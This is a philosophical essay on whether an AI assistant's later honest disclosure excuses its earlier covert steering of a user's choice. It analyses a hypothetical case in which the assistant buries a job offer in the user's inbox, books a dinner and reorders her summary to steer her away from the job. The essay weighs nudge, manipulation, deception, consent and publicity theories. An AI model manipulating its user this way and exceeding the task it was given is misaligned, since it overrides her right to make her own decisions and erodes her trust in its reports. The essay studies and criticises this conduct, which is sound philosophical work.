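# Does later disclosure excuse an AI's earlier covert steering of a person's choices?

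## The question, an example, and the terms it turns on

Covert steering means arranging what a person sees, or when and how her options are presented, to influence her choice without her knowing it. Shopkeepers, doctors and relatives have always done some of it. An AI assistant that manages someone's mail, diary and bookings has far more room to do it, because it handles so much of what reaches her. Suppose such an assistant steers a person towards the choice it thinks best for her, says nothing at the time, and tells the truth when she later asks. Has it behaved acceptably? Most of the ideas needed to answer this come from older debates about nudging (shifting people's choices by changing how options are presented), informed consent in medicine, and paternalism (interfering with people for their own good).

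### Mara and the job abroad

Mara has an assistant that runs her calendar, inbox and travel. A recruiter offers her a job abroad and gives her a deadline. The assistant judges that she would be happier refusing, so it books her a dinner with an old friend on the eve of the deadline, places the recruiter's message low in her inbox, and leads her morning summary with news of her sister's health. It tells her nothing false. The friend is free that night, the sister is ill, and the recruiter's message is there for her to open. Mara refuses the job. Two weeks later, she notices something odd about that week and asks the assistant whether it arranged things that way. It gives her a full and honest answer, but the firm has already hired someone else.

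The assistant is trying to help Mara, and it may be right about the job. It has no hidden aim of its own or its maker's, unlike the AI advisers in one experiment on how people take advice.

The moment at which she learns of the steering matters a good deal, so the example needs five variants.

| Variant | What the assistant does | What Mara can do once she knows |
|---|---|---|
| Told before | Says that it thinks she should refuse, and how it would like to arrange her week, before arranging anything | Forbid it, or argue |
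| Told at the time | Makes the same arrangements and adds a note giving its reason for each | Open the recruiter's message first, cancel the dinner, discount the summary |
| Told next day | Keeps quiet until she has refused, then tells her unasked the following day | Ask the recruiter to reopen the offer, which is still possible |
| Told on asking | Tells her everything two weeks later, because she asks | Complain, or get rid of the assistant; the job has gone |
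| Never told | Would tell her everything, but she never asks | Nothing |

The steering in the first two variants is not covert, and they serve as comparisons. In the last two, the assistant does exactly the same things and is equally ready to answer; the only difference is that Mara gets curious in one of them. Anyone who accepts the steering in "told on asking" because of the honest answer has to decide how to judge "never told", where there is no answer but the assistant has behaved no worse.

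### Nudges, defaults and manipulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler defined a "nudge" as a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices while leaving every option open and easy to take. The standard example, which Gerald Dworkin discusses in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, is a cafeteria that puts the healthy food at eye level. The recruiter's message is this kind of nudge, since Mara only has to scroll down. The dinner fits the definition less well, because it fills the evening when she might have reread the offer, and although she is free to cancel, doing that to an old friend is not entirely easy.

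A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Defaults can strongly affect what people do. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, cites a retirement plan in which the share of employees saving rose from 49% to 86% once enrolment became automatic. In Mara's week, the dinner stands unless she cancels it, and the offer lapses unless she accepts it. The assistant set only the first default, but the offer is more likely to lapse if the message about it is low in her inbox.

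Any inbox or summary has to present its contents in some order. Lichtenberg stresses this and retells a case from the legal scholar William Simon's early career as a lawyer. Simon was defending a housekeeper, Mrs. Jones, who was charged with leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident and had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. He gave the points in favour, then those against, and ended by remarking that the deal would not be "total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then covered the same considerations, but put the drawbacks of a trial last, spent slightly longer on the remote chance of jail, and left out the remark about justice. She took the deal. Lichtenberg concludes that the distinction between informing people and nudging them almost always breaks down in practice.

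That is a weaker defense of the assistant than it might seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) answers arguments of this form with an example. Jones can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't mean he may deliberately bump a rival for the same job out of the door as it closes. Likewise, Mara's inbox had to have some order, but the assistant chose this one to change her mind about the job.

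Mara can see the order, too, and she can see the dinner in her calendar. Dworkin distinguishes nudges whose features are visible to the person from nudges whose purpose is also clear to her. The assistant's arrangements are of the first kind, because it kept their purpose from her.

In the broad sense, manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether it must also be hidden. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that it must, meaning that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and could not easily become aware of it. Mara's case does not clearly meet the second condition, because she could have found out by typing one question, though for two weeks she had no reason to type it. A more general objection to their view is that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure look like manipulation but are done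 openly.

Robert Noggle's account of manipulation does not require secrecy. On his account, you manipulate someone when you try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards proper to them. Her attention falls short when she dwells on something less relevant to her choice. This test gives different results for the assistant's three moves. The recruiter's message was probably the most important thing in the inbox that week, so pushing it down looks manipulative. The sister's illness may be an excellent reason to stay in the country, in which case the summary drew Mara's attention to the right place. The move involving the dinner could count as manipulative or not.

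*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) calls an AI system's output manipulative if it is likely to change people's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. The definition was written for text, so applying it to a dinner booking stretches it. It is still useful because it depends on likely effects, and we can apply it without first settling whether software has intentions.

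### Why "it never lied" does not settle whether it deceived her

A defender of the assistant can correctly say that it never lied, because it made no insincere statement. Carson argues in *Lying, deception, and related concepts* that any reasonable definition of lying requires one. Carson defines deception more broadly, roughly as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, which a person can do without saying anything false, or anything at all. James Edwin Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, borrows Kant's example of someone who, to catch a thief, packs a bag as though leaving on holiday. Mahon adds that one can also deceive by keeping silent, or by saying something true that implies something false.

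Mara may have falsely believed that her inbox was sorted by importance, or that the dinner was on that night because the friend had no other free evening. If the assistant arranged things so that she would form or keep such beliefs, it deceived her, even if every sentence it wrote was true.

But perhaps, like most people, she had no view about why her inbox looked as it did. Then she was ignorant rather than mistaken, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant is deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count it as deception to prevent someone from gaining a true belief, as when a person hides part of the newspaper so that someone else will not read about a distant earthquake. Mahon has argued that this keeps the reader ignorant without deceiving her, since she ends up with no false belief. Many philosophers also hold that deception has to be intentional, and on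 that view the assistant would not have deceived Mara if it aimed at the refusal without aiming at any belief of hers about her inbox.

The verdict therefore depends on what Mara believed and what the assistant was trying to make her believe, and we can't determine either just by checking that every sentence in the transcript is true.

Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, holds that deception is normally worse than manipulation, and that manipulation is quite often permissible. If Cohen is right, how wrong the steering was depends a good deal on whether Mara was mistaken or merely uninformed. AI companies' own standards can also cover more than false statements. In *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), its account of how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid deceptive actions.

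### Her permission and her own good

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, understanding what she is permitting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial medical intervention on a competent adult is impermissible without it, even if it would help her, with an exception for severe danger to others. According to the same entry, people consent to an act under a description, and this point matters more for Mara. She agreed to let the assistant run her calendar and sort her mail as clerical help, but nobody asked her whether it could use those tasks to keep her in the country. It is debatable whether a medical rule should apply to an assistant that manages email, but a decision about a job abroad is not trivial.

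Paternalism is interference with a person's choice, without her consent, for her own good. Dworkin's analysis has three conditions, and two of them plainly hold. The assistant acted without Mara's consent, since she did not know what it was doing, and it acted only because it thought she would be better off. The third condition is interference with her liberty or autonomy. She still had all her options, which counts against interference. But Dworkin lists withholding information that a person has a right to have as a clear case of interference, and Mara can reasonably claim a right to know why her own assistant is rearranging her week.

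Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalists, who will correct only a person's choice of means, from strong ones, who will overrule her ends. The assistant thinks Mara would be happier at home. If her goal is happiness and she has misjudged the job, the assistant is correcting her means. If she wants the job because it is difficult and important, and knows it may make her miserable, the assistant is replacing her end with its own.

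### Four things an admission might supply

Whether later disclosure excuses covert steering is more than one question, because excusing an act differs from justifying it. In *A Plea for Excuses*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1956) explains that someone accused of a bad act can justify it by accepting responsibility but denying that the act was bad, or excuse it by admitting that the act was bad but denying full responsibility. If you dropped a tea-tray, "an emotional storm was about to break out" would be a justification, and "there was a wasp" would be an excuse.

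A justification of the steering would show that it was right, or at least permissible. The assistant may be able to justify it by saying that Mara was about to make a bad mistake. But this justification depends on facts about Mara and the job, so it would be just as strong if she had never asked. The honest answer only tells her what the justification is. It is disputed whether the answer, or her reaction to it, can add anything to that justification.

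An excuse would remove the assistant's blame, but full honesty can make things worse for the assistant. If a sorting fault had moved the message down the inbox, a truthful account would reveal an excuse. In Mara's case, the truthful account is that the assistant moved it down on purpose, and Austin lists "on purpose" and "deliberately" among the expressions that aggravate, the opposites of excuses.

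Mitigation reduces blame without removing it. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, points out that a court must either convict or not, so mitigating factors affect only the sentence. Judging everyday wrongs requires no such either-or verdict, and justification and excuse both come in degrees. Mara may well think less badly of an assistant that owned up at once than of one that stalled. Gardner also treats denial of responsibility as a separate defence, because someone who is not responsible for an act has no need to justify or excuse it. A reader who thinks that software cannot be responsible for anything will want to put the questions about blame to the company that built it, but can still ask whether the steering was right.

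Repair is help in undoing the damage. An admission helps, since Mara cannot try to reopen an offer if she does not know she was steered away from it. But Walker (2006), in *Making Amends*, holds that an act counts as amends only if it comes from accepting responsibility for a wrong; otherwise, help is merely kind or generous. "Yes, I arranged it, and I would do the same again" is a full and honest answer, but it does not make amends by Walker's standard.

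Someone could therefore consistently hold that the assistant's answer neither justifies nor excuses the steering, but mitigates it a little and helps a good deal with repair. How much it helps with repair also depends on timing, because in "told next day" Mara may still get the job.

### Five positions

Five positions on the case are worth separating.

1. Hidden steering is wrong when the assistant does it, whatever it says later.
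2. Steering is acceptable if the assistant would be willing to defend it openly to Mara.
3. Mara's approval after the fact, once she knows what happened, can make the steering right.
4. General permission from Mara beforehand, together with a full account afterwards, is enough.
5. An honest admission reduces the blame and helps with repair, but the wrong remains.

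## First view: hidden steering is wrong when it is done, whatever is said later

On the first view, the assistant's wrong to Mara was complete by the time she refused the job. Its honest answer two weeks later was welcome, and lying then would have been a further wrong, but the answer came too late to affect how she made her decision. People who hold this view can argue for it from what hidden influence does to a decision or from the purpose of consent.

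### Manipulation as hidden influence

The fullest account of hidden influence comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, written with targeted advertising and ride-hailing apps in mind. They start from the idea that you can influence a person's decision by changing their options or by changing how they understand them. In their example, a car dealership manager wants her sales staff to work late in summer. She can point out that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so there are more commissions to earn. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what she is offering, weigh it and say no. She could also threaten to fire anyone who leaves on time, which is coercion because it leaves the staff only one acceptable option.

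Persuasion is usually fine and coercion usually isn't, but Susser and colleagues stress that both leave a person's ability to make decisions intact. An employee who is coerced into staying knows what is happening. She sees that she has no acceptable alternative, decides to stay, and can explain why. Coercion limits her options, whereas manipulation interferes with how she decides. A manipulator gets her to act as he wants without her knowing that he is part of the reason, so her own explanation of what she did is incomplete.

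On this account, the only strictly necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. The things the manipulator uses can be in plain sight, like the dinner in Mara's calendar. Manipulators typically also exploit a person's weaknesses and tailor their methods to her, and tailoring makes manipulation more worrying. The assistant's steering was closely tailored, since it relied on what it knew about one friend and one sister.

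Two examples show why it matters so much whether steering is hidden. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink. In the first example, your friends want company and keep putting the finest martinis in front of you until you give in. In the second, your friends know that you would rather not drink and that you worry about your weight, so they post articles about alcohol and calories where you are likely to see them, and you stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group manipulated you, even though they moved you towards what you agree is the better decision. You knew what the first group was doing and could take it into account.

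The friends with the articles are much like Mara's assistant. They told you nothing false, meant well, and may have been right. If anything, they have the better excuse, since you had already agreed that you should not drink, whereas Mara had not decided to stay at home.

The account also explains why finding out later does not help. Once we know that someone is trying to get us to do something, we can take that into account when we decide. If Mara had known just before the deadline that the assistant wanted her to refuse, she might have reread the offer, asked why, or decided that the assistant had a point. Two weeks later, it is too late to use that information in her decision. In "told next day" she may get to decide again, because the recruiter can still reopen the offer, but she would be doing so after already saying no.

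The assistant also can't defend itself by showing that Mara would have refused anyway. On this account, manipulation interferes with how a person decides, whatever the outcome. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a shorter article by the same authors, applies the point to well-meaning influence. Someone who secretly gets you to eat better and work harder improves your life, but you no longer understand why you live as you do. The article quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, and feels this more strongly about what career to follow and where to work, the two things Mara was deciding.

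Susser and colleagues think manipulation always does some harm but is not always wrong, because a large enough benefit can outweigh the harm, as when manipulating someone is the only way to save his life. So a defender of the first view has to add that nothing like that was at stake for Mara. This seems right, since the worst the assistant feared was that she would be less happy abroad, and it had time to tell her about that worry.

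Mara could have uncovered the steering with one question, so the definition in the shorter article, read strictly, lets the assistant off.

The longer article's wording supports the first view better, because it allows an influence to count as hidden also when it undermines assumptions that people can usually rely on. Sunstein had objected that hiddenness is too hard to define, and asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because anyone who sees such a warning can tell why it is there and roughly how it works. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings, hoping smokers would turn to drink, the public would rightly feel manipulated. Mara could normally assume that her assistant put important messages near the top, so she had no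 reason to ask the question that would have exposed the steering.

The account also requires that the influencer intend the influence to be hidden. The assistant might reply that it didn't mean to hide anything and just saw no need to mention it. One test is whether it would have made the same arrangements if it had to attach a note explaining each one. If it would have dropped them because a note would spoil the effect, it was relying on her ignorance.

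### Consent has to come first

The other argument starts from what consent does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that informed consent lets a patient, who is not an expert, veto some interventions even when many expert physicians disagree. She may well be wrong about the medicine, but she has the veto because the decision is hers, and she can't use it once the operation is over.

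In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) asks whether it makes sense to object to changing the genes of people not yet born because they have not consented. The answer depends on when consent can be given. A right such as the right not to receive medical treatment without consent protects its holder by making certain acts wrong, even when they would promote the general welfare. She can lift that protection for an act she wants to allow, but she has to do so before the act. If permission could come later, anyone tempted to act could go ahead and hope for the best, and she would have very little protection. Gunderson borrows an example from Tziporah Kasachkoff, in which a thief takes your property and you later approve. Your approval does not turn the theft into a loan. What looks like later consent is closer to approval or forgiveness.

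Some philosophers disagree, among them Chwang (2009), who argues that later consent can work the same way as prior consent. But the assistant can't yet appeal even to that argument, because it has only told Mara what it did, and she has not approved. If her approval could not give her control over that week after the fact, merely being told what happened certainly can't.

Criminal law treats consent similarly. According to *It's Good to Be Autonomous*, it gives limited recognition to consent given beforehand and none to consent given afterwards. The legal scholar Peter Westen has used this to test theories of why consent matters. The total rejection of later consent is hard to explain if consent matters because it serves people's own interests, as John Stuart Mill held. It is easier to explain if each person is sovereign over her own life, as Joel Feinberg held, although Westen thinks neither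 theory accounts for everything the law does here. The difference matters for Mara because learning later that she was happier at home would largely excuse the assistant if it owed her only a good result, but would not settle whether it wronged her if the decision was hers to make.

Mara's permission for clerical work did not cover changing her mind about the job, so the assistant needed separate permission to do that. In "told before", she can refuse permission. In "told at the time", the assistant has acted without asking, but she can open the message and cancel the dinner before either arrangement affects her. In the other three variants, she has no say in how the assistant influences her refusal. Holders of the first view therefore judge "told on asking" and "never told" alike. This counts in their favor, because the two differ only in whether Mara is curious enough to ask.

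### Who has to ask

Disclosure on request also puts the burden on the wrong party. The assistant knows that it steered Mara and could easily tell her, while she does not know that there is anything to ask about. To protect herself, she would have to question every ordering, reminder and booking, even though most would be innocent. People also tend to ask when something looks odd, so disclosure on request works worst against the most skilful steering, which gives Mara no reason to ask.

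Susser and colleagues make a similar complaint about American data regulation. It leaves individuals to manage what companies do with information about them, but people cannot resist an influence they do not know about, and they often learn of it only after the harm is done. In *Invisible Influence*, Susser (2019) argues that organisations using software that adapts to each user should be entirely open about using it, what they want it to achieve and how it works. By that standard, the assistant should have told Mara that it had arranged her week, that it hoped she would refuse the job, and how the dinner, the inbox and the summary were supposed to bring that about.

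### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is the wrong thing to focus on, because people can manipulate each other openly. In one counterexample, from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels her trip out of guilt. In another, from Moti Gorin, a worker who wants a promotion sets out to tempt his rival, a recovering alcoholic, back to drink, and doesn't hide his reason.

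Zaire, who works in online marketing, knows exactly why she sees so many advertisements for baby products as she nears thirty, yet she starts to doubt her plan not to have children. Marianne, a moderate Republican, knows that the radicals she follows on Twitter are trying to stir up her emotions, but she still ends up resentful. If both women are being manipulated, as Klenk thinks, then manipulation does not have to be hidden.

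Klenk's deeper objection is that if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Suppose a car salesman plays on a customer's pride and the customer notices. Whether the salesman acted manipulatively should depend on what he did, not on how alert the customer was. The hidden-influence theory also suggests that victims who could have noticed are partly at fault, and that governments should educate the public, when Klenk thinks they should restrain the salesmen. Klenk agrees with the theory's supporters that the burden belongs on the influencer, but thinks their theory shifts it to the victim.

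On Klenk's own account, manipulation is careless influence. Someone acts manipulatively if he tries to get another person to do, think or feel something and disregards whether his method shows her any reasons she may have for doing so. He may plan carefully and still be careless in this sense, because he would have used the method even if it had shown her no reasons. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renamed this the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested laziness, and applied it to systems that may have no intentions. A video site's recommender can be manipulative because its function is to keep people watching, and it picks videos without regard to showing them reasons to watch.

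Mara's assistant does care whether she has good reasons to refuse, but that doesn't make its steering acceptable. Klenk says that well-meaning officials who design nudges may likewise care about people's reasons without caring whether the nudge reveals them. Pushing the recruiter's message down the inbox reveals no reason to refuse, and makes the reasons to accept harder to find. The sister's illness is a reason to stay, so it matters why the assistant put it first. If the assistant would have led with old holiday photographs had those worked better, it didn't care whether it revealed Mara's reasons, even though it happened to reveal one.

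If Klenk is right, disclosure alone does not remove the wrong, whether it comes early or late. The fault lies in why the assistant chose its methods, and telling Mara about them does not change that. An assistant could announce that it had put the recruiter near the bottom because Mara rarely scrolls that far, and it would be both open and manipulative. But in "told at the time", the assistant gives its reason for each arrangement before Mara decides. If it does this so that she can judge those reasons for herself, it is no longer indifferent to whether she sees them, and its influence is closer to ordinary advice. A late explanation can't have this effect, because she has already decided.

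Susser and colleagues answer some of this. They deny that either the guilt trip or the case of the alcoholic is manipulation. They argue that the influencer has coerced the target if she cannot resist, and that if she can, she has simply acted on bad reasons.

That is unconvincing for the alcoholic, since someone who relapses after weeks of deliberate temptation has neither faced a threat nor weighed a bad argument. Their answer to the problem of the alert customer is better. They distinguish manipulation, which happens only if the influence works, from manipulative practices, strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. They object even to practices that fail, so they can still criticize the salesman whose customer sees through him.

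A simpler reply in Mara's case is that Klenk's examples show at most that manipulation can be open. The first view depends only on the claim that hiding the steering wronged her, and open guilt trips are not evidence against that. Secrecy makes manipulation worse without being essential to it, as violence does with theft. An assistant that buries the recruiter's message and tells Mara so uses the same method for the same purpose as one that buries it and keeps quiet, but only the first gives her a chance to do something about it.

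Klenk's account also leaves open whether the assistant did wrong, because it does not make manipulation wrong by definition. Parents often influence young children without showing them reasons, and Klenk suspects that this is often permissible. The account covers much ordinary selling too, and Klenk later acknowledged that keeping the account from becoming too broad is a challenge.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can be fully autonomous even while someone manipulates her, and that it takes empirical testing to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy. If so, we can't assume that the assistant damaged Mara's autonomy. The argument from consent does not need that assumption, just as a neighbour who takes your car without asking has wronged you even if he brings it back undamaged with a full tank.

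### Something has to come first in the inbox

Defenders of nudging object that an inbox must have some order, and that any order will influence the reader. Thaler and Sunstein add that whoever arranges people's options might as well use that influence to benefit those people. If every arrangement does influence people, then some undisclosed influence is not wrong, because nobody could avoid or list all of it.

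Holders of the first view can accept that sorting Mara's mail by date, sender or deadline might also have affected her decision. But she could have learned any of those rules once and relied on it from then on, whereas the order the assistant chose, like Jones's shove on the subway, was aimed at a particular result.

It also matters that the assistant arranged things for one particular person. Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria displays the same food in the same place for everyone. Susser asks what we should think of a cafeteria that rearranged itself for each person who walked in, and points out that websites and apps already do this. Susser and colleagues consider even the ordinary cafeteria plausibly manipulative, though perhaps justified. Readers who find that too harsh can still object to the personalised version.

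The reply is less clear-cut for an assistant, because Mara probably wants her mail sorted by importance, not date, and the assistant cannot judge importance without some idea of what matters in her life. Suppose it sincerely thinks the job would be bad for her and ranks the recruiter's message low for that reason. It could claim to have sorted by importance, as she wanted. But a message can be important to a decision even if it favors the option the assistant dislikes. One test is whether the assistant would have put the message at the top if it had reached the opposite view about the job, with everything else the same. If so, it was using the order to promote its own view.

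A very capable assistant may also be able to predict that Mara will accept the job if it sorts her messages by deadline and refuse if it sorts them by sender. It then can't claim that the effect was an accident. Foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it, but that distinction is a weak defense if the assistant picks whichever ordinary rule produces the result it wants. It would do better to let Mara choose the rule, or to settle on one before the offer arrives. If it still thinks she should refuse, it can leave the recruiter's message where the rule puts it and add a note saying it thinks she would be happier at home.

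## Second view: steering is acceptable if the AI would openly own up to it

Suppose you are trying to eat healthily, and a friend giving a party puts the potato chips in a far corner for your sake. *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness* (Ivanković and Engelen 2019) suggests that you would probably welcome this. The friend doesn't need to announce it, as long as he would cheerfully admit it if you asked. Holders of the second view think Mara's assistant is like this friend. They don't think keeping quiet is wrong in itself, as long as the assistant would openly admit the influence, and its full answer to Mara suggests that it would.

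The view is appealing partly because nobody can announce everything. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which the US government moved the signature box on some suppliers' rebate forms from the end to the beginning. Over three months, those suppliers acknowledged owing an extra $1.59 million. Lichtenberg finds it implausible that anyone had to approve the position of the box first. An assistant makes many choices as small as where to put a box every week, and if it attached a note to each, Mara would soon stop reading them.

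### What the publicity test demands

The second view rests on the publicity test, the rule that an influence is acceptable only if the influencer would be willing to defend it openly to the people influenced. Immanuel Kant gave an early version in 1795, writing that actions affecting other people's rights are wrong if the principle behind them is incompatible with being made public. The idea is now most often associated with the political philosopher John Rawls, who traced it to Kant through Kurt Baier. *Publicity in morality* (2010) explains the idea as a requirement that moral rules be fit to be widely known, taught to children and used to justify one's conduct to others.

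Thaler and Sunstein's version of this view, which they took from Rawls, forbids a government to choose any policy that it could not, or would not, openly justify to its citizens. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) quote Thaler and Sunstein's two reasons in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*. A government that adopts a policy it could not defend risks embarrassment if the facts come out, and it fails to respect its citizens because it treats them as tools. Thaler and Sunstein also recommended the principle to the private sector, so it would cover a company that builds assistants.

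The principle requires those who set a policy to be willing to defend it in public, but they don't have to notify each person each time. A cafeteria can therefore meet it without telling any diner why the fruit comes first. Sunstein later argued that the public should also be able to scrutinise nudge policies in advance where feasible, but even that wouldn't require telling each diner.

Mara's assistant does well by this standard. It would have been just as willing to explain itself in "never told" as in "told on asking", so the two variants are equally acceptable on the second view, as they are on the first. Its honest answer is evidence that it was willing to answer all along, but doesn't excuse the steering. If the steering was acceptable, it was acceptable before she asked.

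The test rules out some well-meant steering. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that this opinion should also be kept fairly secret. An assistant that followed Sidgwick might steer Mara for her own good and then lie to her about it for the same reason.

But the test is easy to pass. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Kant meant it only as a necessary condition, so a principle can pass and still be wrong. Hansen and Jespersen object that willingness to defend a policy is compatible with straightforward paternalism. A father who reads his adult daughter's letters for her own good may be happy to defend this to anyone, and an assistant that is sure it knows best won't be embarrassed to defend its steering either.

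The test is even easier to pass for someone with power. Kant argued that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because announcing the threat would not defeat its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this suggests the stronger a despot is, the more he can safely publish. Two weeks after the deadline, the assistant is in a similar position, since nothing it admits can bring the job back. If it had announced its plan at the start of the week, Mara might have reread the offer. Its willingness to confess afterwards is therefore much weaker evidence in its favour than willingness to announce the plan beforehand would have been.

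Thaler and Sunstein rejected government use of subliminal advertising even if the government disclosed it in advance, because people cannot see such influence and so cannot monitor it. That objection depends on a further requirement, beyond willingness to disclose, that the publicity principle does not contain.

### Being able to unmask the influence

The philosopher Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, tried to identify the further requirement. A government could fight obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. It could announce that it uses subliminal images, just as it could announce that it uses nudges. Bovens calls this openness about the kind of technique "type interference transparency". Since both techniques can have it, it can't explain why nudges would be acceptable and subliminal images would not.

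The two cases differ in what Bovens calls token interference transparency, or openness about each particular instance. A diner can recognise at the time that the cafeteria has put the healthy food first, but a viewer cannot notice the carrot-eaters without special equipment.

For Bovens, it may be enough that each nudge is transparent in principle, so that a watchful person could identify the intention behind it and raise the alarm. He doesn't require a sign beside the food explaining its arrangement, partly because he thinks these techniques work best when people don't notice them. He wants ordinary people, as well as experts with equipment, to be able to detect nudges, because even if a majority voted for a government that nudges, the minority who dislike it need some way to protect themselves.

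Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* discusses the related worry that nudges are too inconspicuous for individuals or democracies to control. Ivanković and Engelen report that Schmidt refines Bovens's test so that people should be able to spot a nudge and understand its purpose without unreasonable effort.

An assistant that answers truthfully looks like the best case for this view. *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* (De Marco and Douglas, 2023) lists three kinds of fact that a diner might need to know: that the healthy food is at eye level, that its position may affect her choice, and that someone put it there for that reason. She can see where the food is, but she may know nothing about the psychology, and it may be hard to tell whether anyone planned the display. Mara can learn all three kinds of fact about her week by asking the assistant one question.

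Governments would have to do much more to make their citizens equally watchful. Ivanković and Engelen propose basic education about biases, a public register of nudges, public debate about their aims, and expert whistleblowers. Mara does not need to study biases if the assistant will explain what it did and why.

De Marco and Douglas also distinguish four things people mean when they call a nudge transparent. Here is how each bears on Mara's case before she refuses the job.

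| Kind of transparency | What it requires | Does the steering have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical disclosure | The influencer is willing or able to defend the policy, which would mean revealing the facts | Yes |
| Actual disclosure | The influencer reveals the facts | No |
| Hypothetical awareness | The person, if watchful, can easily find out the facts | Yes, if asking counts |
| Actual awareness | The person knows the facts | No |

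It is debatable whether steering should count as transparent if Mara can discover it only by asking the assistant. Bovens wanted people to be able to see through an influence for themselves, whereas Mara has to take the word of the assistant that steered her. Hansen and Jespersen call a nudge transparent only if the person can reasonably be expected to work out its intention and means as a result of the intervention itself. Hansen's later *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics* adds that she must be able to work out who is behind it. Mara can't work out any of this from seeing a message low in an inbox. Still, if the assistant reliably tells the truth, it is hard to see why she should prefer working things out to being told.

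A more serious problem is that asking would also reveal subliminal images. Suppose the assistant had flashed pictures of Mara's home town between her emails, too quickly for her to see, and would have admitted it if she asked. She could have discovered the pictures as easily as the reason for the dinner, yet Bovens's test is supposed to rule out subliminal images.

The defender can reply that Mara must also be able to resist the influence once she knows about it. Ivanković and Engelen say something similar about an example from Christian Coons and Michael Weber, in which someone learns that he is about to be forcibly injected with a love potion, but the warning doesn't help him. Ivanković and Engelen refuse to endorse any nudge that people cannot resist, disclosed or not. This requirement would rule out the flashed pictures if knowing about them would not help Mara resist them, but it would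 allow the dinner and the inbox, since she can cancel the dinner and scroll through the inbox.

### A good policy and a bad act

The assistant could probably defend a policy of reminding Mara, before big decisions, of the people she would be leaving behind, but that doesn't mean it could defend what it did that week. Kant's test applies to the principle behind an act, and the result can depend on how precisely we state that principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a state planning an operation against a local mafia. The state can't announce the date, because the mafiosi would hide, but that hardly makes the operation unjust. The state can openly defend a more general policy of surprise operations.

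An assistant has the same latitude in describing its behavior. If it hides job offers it thinks a user should refuse, it could admit that directly. It could instead say "I help you make decisions you will be happy with," which could also be true but sounds more like advertising than a confession.

The gap between policy and act matters less in an ordinary cafeteria, where anyone can inspect the display and argue about it with the other diners. A public debate about assistants in general would not have told Mara about the dinner with her friend.

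The defender should reply that we can apply the test to the act itself and treat Mara as the public. The assistant told her exactly what it did and why, so it isn't relying on a general policy. This reply is right, but it means we have to judge each arrangement separately. Sunstein (2024) recommends the same for nudges in general, warning that "abstraction can be a trap" because a fair objection to default rules may not apply to reminders.

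The assistant could say, "I put your sister first because I thought you would want to have her in mind", and Mara might well accept that. She would be less likely to accept "I put the offer where you were less likely to reread it." Sunstein (2019) reports a similar pattern in public attitudes. Support is wide for the kinds of nudge that democracies have adopted, but it drops when people suspect the nudgers' motives, or fear that inertia and inattention will leave citizens with outcomes that conflict with their interests or values. The concern about inattention applies here, because moving the recruiter's message down works only if Mara is inattentive.

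Bovens gives another reason to doubt that the assistant could defend itself to Mara. He worries more about nudges that go against people's considered view than about nudges that help them do what they already want on the whole, such as saving more. In one of his more worrying cases, someone makes a choice that people like her usually regret, but she is confident that she will be an exception. The assistant may have excellent evidence that people like Mara regret moving abroad. But if she has thought about this and still expects to be happy there, the assistant is overruling her judgement about herself, which may be correct.

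### Willingness that nobody has called on

Until Mara asks, the assistant's honesty consists only of its willingness to tell her the truth. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch think such willingness is not enough for governments, which should actually inform people of efforts to shape their choices, even if this makes the efforts less effective. De Marco and Douglas add that a nudger's willingness to defend a policy does not by itself make the policy easier to discover.

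The defender can answer that an assistant may be willing to disclose its steering even if nobody asks. A bank may be able to repay its depositors on a day when none of them withdraws money, and inspectors can check that it is. Likewise, we could question the assistant in trial cases to see whether it admits to steering. The defender may add that an assistant that expects to explain itself has a reason to avoid steering people in ways it could not defend.

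The comparison with the bank is partly fair, but depositors know that they have an account. The assistant also has little reason to hold back if its arrangements look so ordinary that it expects nobody to ask about them.

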